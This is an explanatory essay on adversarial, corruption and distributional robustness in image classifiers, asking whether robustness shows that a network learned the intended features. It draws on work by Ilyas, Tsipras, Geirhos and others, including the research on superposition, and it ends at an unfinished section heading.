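# Does robustness to one threat model show that a model learned the intended features?

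## Threat models, features and the inference in question

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classification, in which a neural network learns from labelled photographs to name the object in a new one. During the 2010s these networks reached very high accuracy on standard benchmarks, but researchers also found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate network give a wrong label, and that some accurate networks relied on the wrong part of the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects such cases, including a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned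 to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

If a network fails under a tiny perturbation because it relies on the wrong properties of the image, then a network that withstands such perturbations may rely on the right ones. This inference would be useful because measuring accuracy on altered images is much easier than working out which properties a large network uses. How far the inference holds depends on which alterations the network withstood and on who decides what the right properties are.

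### Worst case, average case and changed data

A threat model is the set of input changes a model is tested against, and the rule for what counts as a failure. The term comes from computer security, where it covers an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Their paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, asks for a threat model even from researchers with no interest in security, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute such a claim by rewriting the network's weights.

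Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. The tester fixes a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbations within budget form a ball around the image, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in that ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the corresponding training goal as a min-max problem:

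min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training.

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. For each batch of images, it looks for perturbations within the budget that raise the network's current loss as much as possible, usually by taking repeated small steps along the gradient. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017 this gave Mądry and colleagues 46% accuracy under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still counted robustness to norm-bounded perturbations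 as a largely unsolved "toy" problem. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. A certificate removes this uncertainty by proving that the output stays the same for every perturbation within the budget.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, averaged over corruptions roughly in proportion to how often they occur in the world. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. These corruptions are not chosen to fool the particular classifier being tested, which makes a large difference. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, point out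 that random noise has to be very strong to fool a typical network, while some tiny, well-aimed perturbation will do so for virtually any image. Taking more random samples does not remove this difference. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) gives a typical definition of distributional robustness, which is that a model keeps performing well when the test distribution shifts. No individual image need be altered. The new data may come from another hospital or camera, or may break a correlation that held in training. Better classifiers tend to do better on all data, so raw accuracy on shifted data is an awkward measure of this robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in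 Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what the trend among standard models would predict from its ordinary accuracy.

The borders between these families are not sharp. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats ImageNet-C as one more shifted distribution, alongside two other ways of stressing a model, scoring it separately on subgroups of the data and checking its answers on matched sets of edited inputs. The definitions do not determine whether a model that does well in one family also does well in another, so that has to be measured.

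A threat model for an image classifier can specify exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as failure, but threat models for language models specify neither exactly. Rando and colleagues describe the norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the robustness of an image classifier, and one that at least lets researchers compare methods. Researchers who test a chatbot almost always allow any prompt, and sometimes allow the attacker to retrain the weights as well. They count "harmful" output as failure, but the term has no formal definition. If any harmful output counted, asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence would be a successful attack whenever it complied, though this uncovers no new weakness. A report that a chatbot "withstood attack" is therefore less informative than a similar report about an image classifier.

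### Features, and who decides which are intended

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. Examples include how furry a picture looks and the brightness of its bottom-left pixel. They scale every feature to mean zero and variance one and code the two possible labels y as +1 and −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over inputs x is above zero, which means that it correlates positively with the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary chooses the worst perturbation of each image within a fixed budget. It is non-robust if the adversary can reverse the correlation within that budget.

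That definition does not refer to the task's purpose. An intended feature, which many papers call a "core feature", is a property of the input that the task's designers would accept as a reason for the answer. A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives background, texture and secondary objects as examples of spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) makes the distinction formal with a linear model in which the label depends on the input only through the core features, so the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. This version is precise, but it works because the modellers had already sorted the features into core and spurious,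 and the features of a photograph do not come sorted.

In practice, people use several standards to sort features into intended and unintended. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how 287 papers used the word "spurious". Only 12 (4%) used it in the statistical sense of non-causal. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was one a human would not have used (53); many papers gave more than one reason. These standards can conflict. The texture of an animal's coat may generalise well to new photographs, even though people recognise animals mostly by shape. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a robust network computes and still disagree about whether it had learned the intended features.

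Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules classify every training image correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new images drawn the same way can't show which rule the network uses. People expect it to use shape, but it learned location, and nothing in the training data indicates which of the two is right.

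A pixel norm cannot distinguish intended features from spurious ones, because it measures only how much an image has changed, and which features are intended depends on the purpose for which someone collected the images. Suppose the designers of a cow classifier had instead wanted a pasture detector. They could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and every norm and correlation would have been the same, but grass would have been the intended feature rather than a spurious one.

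Researchers get closer to that purpose with the oracle label, the answer that careful human judges would give for an input, including an altered one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the oracle as a function that labels every possible input with either a class or "unlabelable". The usual adversarial threat model assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes this label. The assumption is reasonable for very small budgets but can fail for larger ones, because a perturbation's norm is a poor measure of how much it changes an input's meaning. In the paper's example, two perturbations of a goldfinch photograph both have ℓ2 size 19, but one replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other, random noise, leaves a speckled goldfinch.

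An ideal distance measure would always place images with the same oracle label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because labelling each new image like its nearest labelled neighbour under that measure would give a perfect classifier. An oracle also provides labels without reasons, so a model's agreement with it on a set of test images does not show which feature produced the agreement.

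### Three classifiers

To illustrate the inference, this example adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which combines one strong feature that is right 95% of the time with many faint ones that are jointly almost always right. The example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and describes each image with three numbers. The shape feature is ±1, and its sign always matches the class. The background is ±2, and its sign matches 95% of the time. A faint pattern is ±0.05, and its sign matches 99% of the time. The designers intend the model to use shape. Three classifiers each use only the sign of a different number.

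| Test | Uses shape | Uses background | Uses faint pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget 1.5 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Background randomised, no perturbation | 100% | 50% | 99% |

With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can push the faint pattern from 0.05 to −0.05, reversing its sign on every image. The same budget lowers shape only from 1 to 0.9 and background from 2 to 1.9, so neither changes sign. The worst-case correlations with the label are 0.90 for shape, 0.85 for background and −1.02 for the faint pattern. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, shape and background are therefore robust features, and the faint pattern is a useful non-robust feature.

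With a budget of 1.5, shape can fall from 1 to −0.5, while the background never drops below 0.5 on the side where it started. The intended feature is now non-robust and the spurious one is still robust, simply because the background has larger values. But if human judges also go by shape, an adversary who reverses the shape has changed the correct answer, and the classifier gets the zero in the shape column for following that change. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) calls an attack oracle-invariant if people would keep their label and oracle-sensitive if they would change it. The ordinary definition of robust accuracy counts a changed prediction as a failure of the model under either kind of attack.

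Suppose an evaluator knows that a trained network is one of these three classifiers but not which one, so each starts with a probability of one third. The evaluator tests the network at a budget of 0.1, where passing requires a robust accuracy of at least 90%, and it passes. The shape and background classifiers were certain to pass and the faint-pattern classifier was certain to fail, so by Bayes' rule the probabilities become one half for shape, one half for background and zero for the faint pattern. The result makes it more likely that the network learned shape, the intended feature, but it raises the probability of the background by the same amount, and repeating the test can't distinguish the two.

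The equal starting probabilities were generous to shape. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats a fully reliable core feature alongside an imperfect spurious one as a canonical case, and in that case the core feature is usually assumed to be harder to learn. Suppose the evaluator had instead started with a probability of three fifths for the background and one fifth for each of the other two features. After the pass, the probabilities are three quarters for the background and one quarter for shape, so the odds between them are still three to one. Better starting odds have to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that in the star and moon problem, a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut that the fully connected one took.

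Plain accuracy already separates the shape classifier, at 100%, from the background classifier, at 95%. The perturbation adds nothing to this separation, because both classifiers score exactly the same with and without it. The difference comes entirely from the one image in twenty whose background disagrees with its class. If the training and test images contained no such cases, the first two rows would have identical values in the first two columns.

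Randomising the background catches the background classifier, which the small perturbation misses. That classifier's accuracy drops to chance, while the faint-pattern classifier stays at 99%. Each test therefore catches the classifier that the other misses, and in this example, where shape, background and the faint pattern are the only features, a network that passes both must be using shape. Real images contain more candidate features than anyone has listed. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from one training pipeline, differing only in random seed, could match on ordinary test data and diverge on stress tests. Networks also blend features, and neither test rules out partial reliance on the background. A classifier that adds three times the shape to the background scores 100% on both tests, because the shape's contribution of 3 outweighs the background's 2 even after a perturbation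 of 0.1. If the background's strength is doubled, however, the classifier errs on every image where background and shape disagree.

To learn about a model's features, an evaluator needs to ask which rivals to the intended feature a given test rules out, since "is the model robust?" is too coarse a question. This means naming the rivals, working out how a model relying on each would score, and checking whether the scores differ. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing standards, would partly meet this need by requiring auditors to state the conditions, measure and interpretation of every robustness test, and to investigate whether a weakness traces back to the features the model relies on.

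### The converse question

Fragility does not show that a model learned the wrong features. This is a separate question from whether robustness shows that it learned the intended ones, though people often confuse the two. The shape classifier, for example, uses the intended feature and still fails completely at a budget of 1.5. An intended feature can also be non-robust. A hairline fracture changes few pixels on an X-ray, but it is what the radiologist is looking for.

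Fragility may have nothing to do with features in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because networks use non-robust features that do predict the label. But they add in a footnote that there may be other causes, and they cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without exploiting any such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs": flaws specific to one set of weights, where the perturbation neither adds nor removes anything predictive. A network could classify images by shape, as intended, and still be fragile because its decision boundary is irregular near some of them.

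Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models. This prediction is a good reason to take such failures seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was an unintended feature or a kink in the decision boundary.

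## Robust and non-robust features

Most of the case for treating robustness as evidence about features comes from work by a group at MIT in 2018 and 2019. The group proposed that tiny perturbations fool ordinary networks because those networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. On this view, adversarial training repairs errors and also changes which patterns the network relies on.

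Under the definitions in the previous section, a feature f is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] is above zero, and robust if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is also above zero. A classifier in the framework of Ilyas and colleagues computes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign. Ordinary training depends only on the first average, so a robust feature has no advantage over an equally predictive non-robust one. Adversarial training computes the loss after the adversary has chosen δ, so a feature that the adversary can reverse raises the loss instead of lowering it.

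These definitions leave open whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, and whether networks use them. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues made two new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set and kept the test photographs unchanged.

### Two altered training sets

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* built a "robustified" set of images in which only robust features were meant to predict the label. Features can't be edited directly, so the paper used an adversarially trained network (ℓ2 budget 0.5) as a filter. For a training photograph of a frog, for example, it started from another training image, chosen at random regardless of class, and adjusted that image's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last hidden layer had similar activations for both images. The adjusted image was then labeled "frog". It contains whatever the robust network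 responds to in the frog photograph. Anything else in it comes from the random starting image and so, on average, doesn't help predict the label.

They then trained a new network on these images without an adversary and attacked it on ordinary test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
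|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered through the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gives 4.5% accuracy under attack at the smaller budget when the network learns from the original images, and 48.2% when it learns from the filtered images. Only the data changed, so the data must be part of why networks are fragile. The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of the gap is because filtered images differ from real ones, since the new network scored 62% on unseen filtered images at the same budget. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so it is unlikely that the images simply encode the filter's weights.

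In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues assigned every training photograph a target class and perturbed it, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network put it in that class. They then labelled the photograph with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks thoroughly mislabelled, because a photograph plainly of a cat may be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than chance (10%).

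With target classes chosen at random, the network scored 63.3%. With a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, it scored 43.7%. The lower score is the stronger evidence because the fixed rule labels every cat in the training set "deer". A network that learned to recognise cats by sight would therefore call the test cats deer and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by shifting the test labels by the same rule, and the network matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. It had mostly learned from the perturbations, even though the visible content of the pictures predicted the training labels perfectly.

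A control experiment makes it less likely that small perturbations alone teach a network to classify photographs. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations, the result reversed, and a new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. The perturbations have to come from a network that uses non-robust features. The main result also held on a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that groups some of its classes into nine broad kinds of animal, with scores of 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for the fixed rule.

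So standard image datasets contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, and a network will learn them even when visible patterns are also available. In ordinary training data, the visible and invisible patterns indicate the same class, but the experiment made them indicate different classes. The 43.7% therefore does not measure how much an ordinary network depends on the invisible patterns.

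The same experiment suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. The better an architecture learned from the perturbations, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled standard networks of that architecture. We would expect this if networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

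### Gradients, representations and transfer

If adversarial training removes patterns that people can't see, what remains should be easier to see. Tsipras and colleagues checked this in 2018 by plotting the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would most affect the network's answer. The plots look like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they follow edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They also attacked both kinds of network with budgets much larger than those used in training. Images altered to fool a standard network still looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those altered to fool an adversarially trained network often looked like members of another class.

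Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one step further in, at the last hidden layer. The activity of this layer is the network's representation of an image, R(x), and the final answer is a linear function of it. Given two unrelated photographs, they altered the first to bring its representation as close as possible to that of the second:

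minimise over δ: ‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

With a standard network, it is easy to alter one photograph so that the network represents it almost exactly as it represents a second, even though it still looks like the first. With a robust network, the altered photograph comes to look like the second. The robust representation is therefore approximately invertible, since someone can recover the main content of the second photograph from its representation, R(x₂), alone. When the search had to stay close to the first photograph, it could match the robust representation only when the allowed distance was far larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Inversion also worked for images from classes that the network had never seen.

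Individual units in that layer were also easier to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues changed images to maximise the activity of a single unit. In robust networks, this produced recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same unit produced the same feature from different starting images. In standard networks, it mostly produced unrecognisable patterns.

These large differences show that training against imperceptible perturbations of a few units changes a network's behaviour far outside that perturbation budget. They are weaker evidence about which features determine the network's answer. If a picture of a cow in a field can be reconstructed from a representation, the representation has kept both the cow and the field, but the reconstruction does not show how heavily the last layer weighs each. Similarly, a gradient could be easy for a person to interpret even if it were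 concentrated on the grass rather than the cow.

Another kind of evidence comes from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for others. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze robust and standard networks trained on ImageNet and fitted only a linear classifier on top for each of 12 new tasks. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, which normally predicts worse transfer, but they scored higher on all 12 tasks, including CIFAR-10 (95.5% versus 81.3%) and a collection of aircraft (44.2% versus 38.5%). On several tasks, including pets and flowers, the difference was tiny. When the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, most of the robust networks' advantage disappeared (98.7% versus 97.7% on CIFAR-10), and the standard networks matched or slightly beat them on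 a few tasks.

The best training budget varied widely by task. It was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how fine the relevant detail is, and they illustrate this with a task in which a single pixel determines the class. If the classes differ in that pixel by less than the budget, a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size cannot tell them apart. The pixel, like the hairline fracture on an X-ray, is an intended feature too small for the budget, so adversarial training could teach a network to ignore it. Salman and colleagues regard why robust networks transfer well as an open problem.

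### From robust to intended

Put together, these results invite the following argument:

1. Standard networks rely partly on predictive features that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on those features.
3. Therefore the features that remain are the intended ones.

The mislabelled training set is good evidence for the first premise. The second is partly true. The adversarially trained network in the table classified 90.8% of test images correctly without an attack and 70.9% under an attack at the budget used in training, so on about one image in five, a perturbation of the kind it had trained against turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even if adversarial training worked perfectly, the conclusion would not follow without a further premise, that the designers would accept every predictive feature that survives the perturbation. Nothing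 above supports that premise, and the background classifier in the previous section is a counterexample.

The robustified training set cannot show that robust features are the intended ones, because the filter preserves whatever the robust network responds to. If that network responds to green when it identifies frogs, the filtered frog images will keep the green, and a network trained on them will learn to use it too.

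Ilyas and colleagues also work through a case in which one can see exactly what decides how much weight a feature keeps. Two classes form two Gaussian clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread. If the directions are independent, the best ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Training against an ℓ2 adversary, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, leaves the mean alone and replaces Σ with

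Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller, roughly speaking, as the budget grows. Suppose one direction has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and another has mean 1 and variance 1. The ordinary weights are 10 and 1. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become about 0.14 and 1.19, and the weights about 0.73 and 0.84. The tightly packed direction had ten times the weight of the other and now has slightly less. Only the spread of the data and the adversary's norm enter the formula. If the tightly packed direction happened to be the one the designers cared about, the result would be the same.

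In the model from Tsipras and colleagues that the three classifiers above adapt, the surviving feature is the less reliable one. They prove that if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), once the adversary's budget is large enough to reverse the many faint features. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate keeps at most 19% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training avoids this drop by discarding the faint features, which lowers ordinary accuracy to 95%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the strong feature is, and the theorem holds whether it is the animal's shape or the background.

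The two premises support only a weaker conclusion. An adversarially trained network relies less on one family of features, and few designers would have accepted those features as reasons for the network's answer, since people cannot see most of them.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the MIT group's replies to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) write that fixing the "bugs" in a model will not be enough and that researchers must also ensure that it learns "the right features", which they don't equate with the robust ones. In their work on representations, they reasoned that people choose the perturbation set, and that choosing changes people ignore should push a network towards features like those people use. Direct comparisons with human perception are needed to show how far it does. This is a reasonable design principle, but a network that ignores one kind of change people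 ignore could still differ from them in how it responds to everything they do notice.

### Objections and replies

In 2019, the online machine learning journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Some of the commenters had run their own experiments.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought that the paper had rediscovered a special case of what researchers who study distribution shift already accepted, that networks exploit superficial regularities. They argued that small adversarial perturbations expose only some of these regularities, and pointed to networks that can classify photographs from high-frequency detail alone, which means nothing to a person. They also argued that adversarial training biases networks towards different superficial regularities instead of removing them. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as further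 evidence that networks use predictive patterns people can't interpret, and agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They did not contest the claim about different regularities, which bears on whether a model learned the intended features. If that claim is right, adversarial training replaces some shortcuts with others. Researchers can test whether this happens in practice by using known spurious features.

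Gabriel Goh showed that robust features leak into the randomly mislabelled set. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. It is robust because an attack with a budget of 0.1 cannot reverse its sign. Random labels start out uncorrelated with the feature, but an attack aimed at the assigned label shifts it by up to 0.1 towards that label. A network could learn from the resulting faint correlation instead of from non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule set to exclude such leakage. In that set the feature starts at −1 relative to the assigned label and the attack can only raise it to −0.9, so it stays negatively correlated with that label. The reply works, but leakage may still explain part of the 63.3% on the randomly mislabelled set, so the 43.7% on the fixed-rule set is the figure to rely on.

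Goh also pointed out that the definitions allow a "useful, non-robust feature" to be built by adding a robust, predictive feature to a fragile, useless one. The sum predicts the label and an adversary can reverse it, but the fragile part predicts nothing. If the features in the experiment had been of this kind, the attack would have flipped only the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-rule set would then have associated the predictive part with the wrong class and failed on the test photographs. It did not fail, and Engstrom and colleagues concluded that their experiments had shown something stronger than their definitions expressed.

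Eric Wallace suspected that the new network was copying the old one, as a student network copies a teacher's answers, and showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled data even without adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network acquires the old one's features, but replied that it can only do well on the test set if those features generalise. To explain how Wallace's results might arise, they imagined a mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on its labels learns the same association, and scores better than chance on real photographs because many frogs do sit on green backgrounds. The example supports their thesis, but it is also a clear case of a feature that is useful, passes from one network to another and is probably robust to small perturbations, yet does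 not justify the label "frog".

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in supervised classification, where the network learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the filtering method described above and trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels; by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image; by filling in masked parts of an image; and by removing noise from an image, as diffusion models do. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on natural images.

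In its worst result across the four methods, the robust version reached 0.791 of natural performance, while the non-robust version reached 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust version did far better when trained with labels than without them, scoring 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet with labels. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and resemble a planted trigger more than an animal's ear or tail.

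This does not undermine the first premise for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels. It strengthens the suspicion that designers would reject non-robust features. Robust features proved useful under every method, but that does not establish the conclusion, because Li and colleagues define a "truly useful" feature as one that works across training methods, which tests generality. A network might well learn to represent grass under all four methods, since grass is visible, widespread and easy to reconstruct.

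Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the robustified set against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues had used. With the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained with labels kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% reported in 2019. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and images filtered through a network robust in that norm, a network trained with labels kept 3.5% and one trained contrastively kept 0.2%. Li and colleagues infer that removing non-robust features from the data is not enough to make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the network. They add that the choice of data augmentation changes such results considerably, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the inference.

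### Fragile networks with the right features

The *Distill* exchange included a small example of vulnerability that comes from the network rather than its features. Preetum Nakkiran built an artificial dataset of squares on which standard networks became vulnerable only when the training labels contained errors or the network overfitted. He also constructed adversarial perturbations that exploit no predictive feature. They did not transfer to other networks, and a new network could learn nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted these as "bugs".

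More recent work proposes a general mechanism, which depends on how a network stores its features. The proposal starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles, so a network that stores 100 features there has to let some directions overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

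aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference. On natural inputs it stays small, because most features are absent from any one image. An adversary can do better. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.05, the network reads feature j as 0.5 stronger although feature j itself has not changed.

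In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of a very small network closely tracked the number of features it stored per dimension, but they were hesitant about how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested both whether superposition affects vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their toy network stores 100 features in 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. Because the network uses more superposition when features are rarer, they varied it indirectly, lowering the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10% across 30 networks. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks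 they compared closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much average overlap between features as the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in a real image classifier, and could measure it only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and assumed that it would be less accurate when features overlap more. It reconstructed ResNet18's activity more accurately when ResNet18 had been adversarially trained. Attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features, 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. Gorton and Lewis take the more accurate reconstruction as evidence that robustness reduces superposition, and can think of no other explanation for it. But it is also consistent with the older account, because a network that had dropped its non-robust features would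 have fewer features to store and so would need less overlap.

The clearest evidence on the converse question comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They devised a task with no wrong features to learn. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. They can therefore work out the correct answer after any perturbation, which nobody can do for photographs. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

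They then varied the width of the network's hidden layer. When the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the network still answered more than 95% of inputs correctly, but attacks succeeded. These attacks closely matched the perturbation predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no successful attack, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. They also varied the correlations between inputs, which determine how a network arranges its features. Attacks on one network worked on another trained from a different random start 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced both networks into the same arrangement.

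Stevinson and colleagues have less direct evidence for image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers and tested whether the overlap between classes in that layer predicted which other classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The narrowest layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%, although the same trend in overlap appeared in other networks that stayed accurate. These measurements concern the shape of the attacks and do not show that removing the overlap would make an image classifier robust. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

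Superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile, so fragility does not imply that the network learned the wrong features. In Gorton and Lewis's task, the narrow and wide networks have the same evidence available and both use it well, but only the narrow one is easy to fool. They say the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network encodes it. Their account does not refute the experiment with the mislabelled training set, since a network can have both non-robust features and features in superposition. They conjecture that superposition might even explain that experiment, if the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful patterns.

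The account also complicates the argument from robustness to intended features, whose second premise assumes that adversarial training works by changing which features a network uses. In the toy networks, adversarial training reduced the overlap between features but left their arrangement very similar. If something similar happens in image classifiers, a network could become more robust by reducing the overlap between the features it already had, and it could still rely on an image's background if it did so before.

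## How closely robust models match human perception

Legible gradients and invertible representations suggest that robust networks use features similar to those people use, but this evidence mostly consists of researchers judging that pictures look meaningful. In stricter tests, people name what they see in images made with the help of a network, and researchers compare their answers with the network's.

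A network can differ from human perception by changing its answer when people would not, or by keeping its answer when people would change theirs. Adversarial training penalises only wrong answers inside the perturbation budget, where people's answers are supposed to stay the same, so any wider match with human perception would be a by-product.

When the task is to name everyday objects, designers usually treat the human answer as the correct one, so a network that confidently gives answers no person would give cannot be relying only on features its designers would accept. A network could still use the intended features without matching people, because designers may accept features that people would not use.

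### Perturbations that change people's minds

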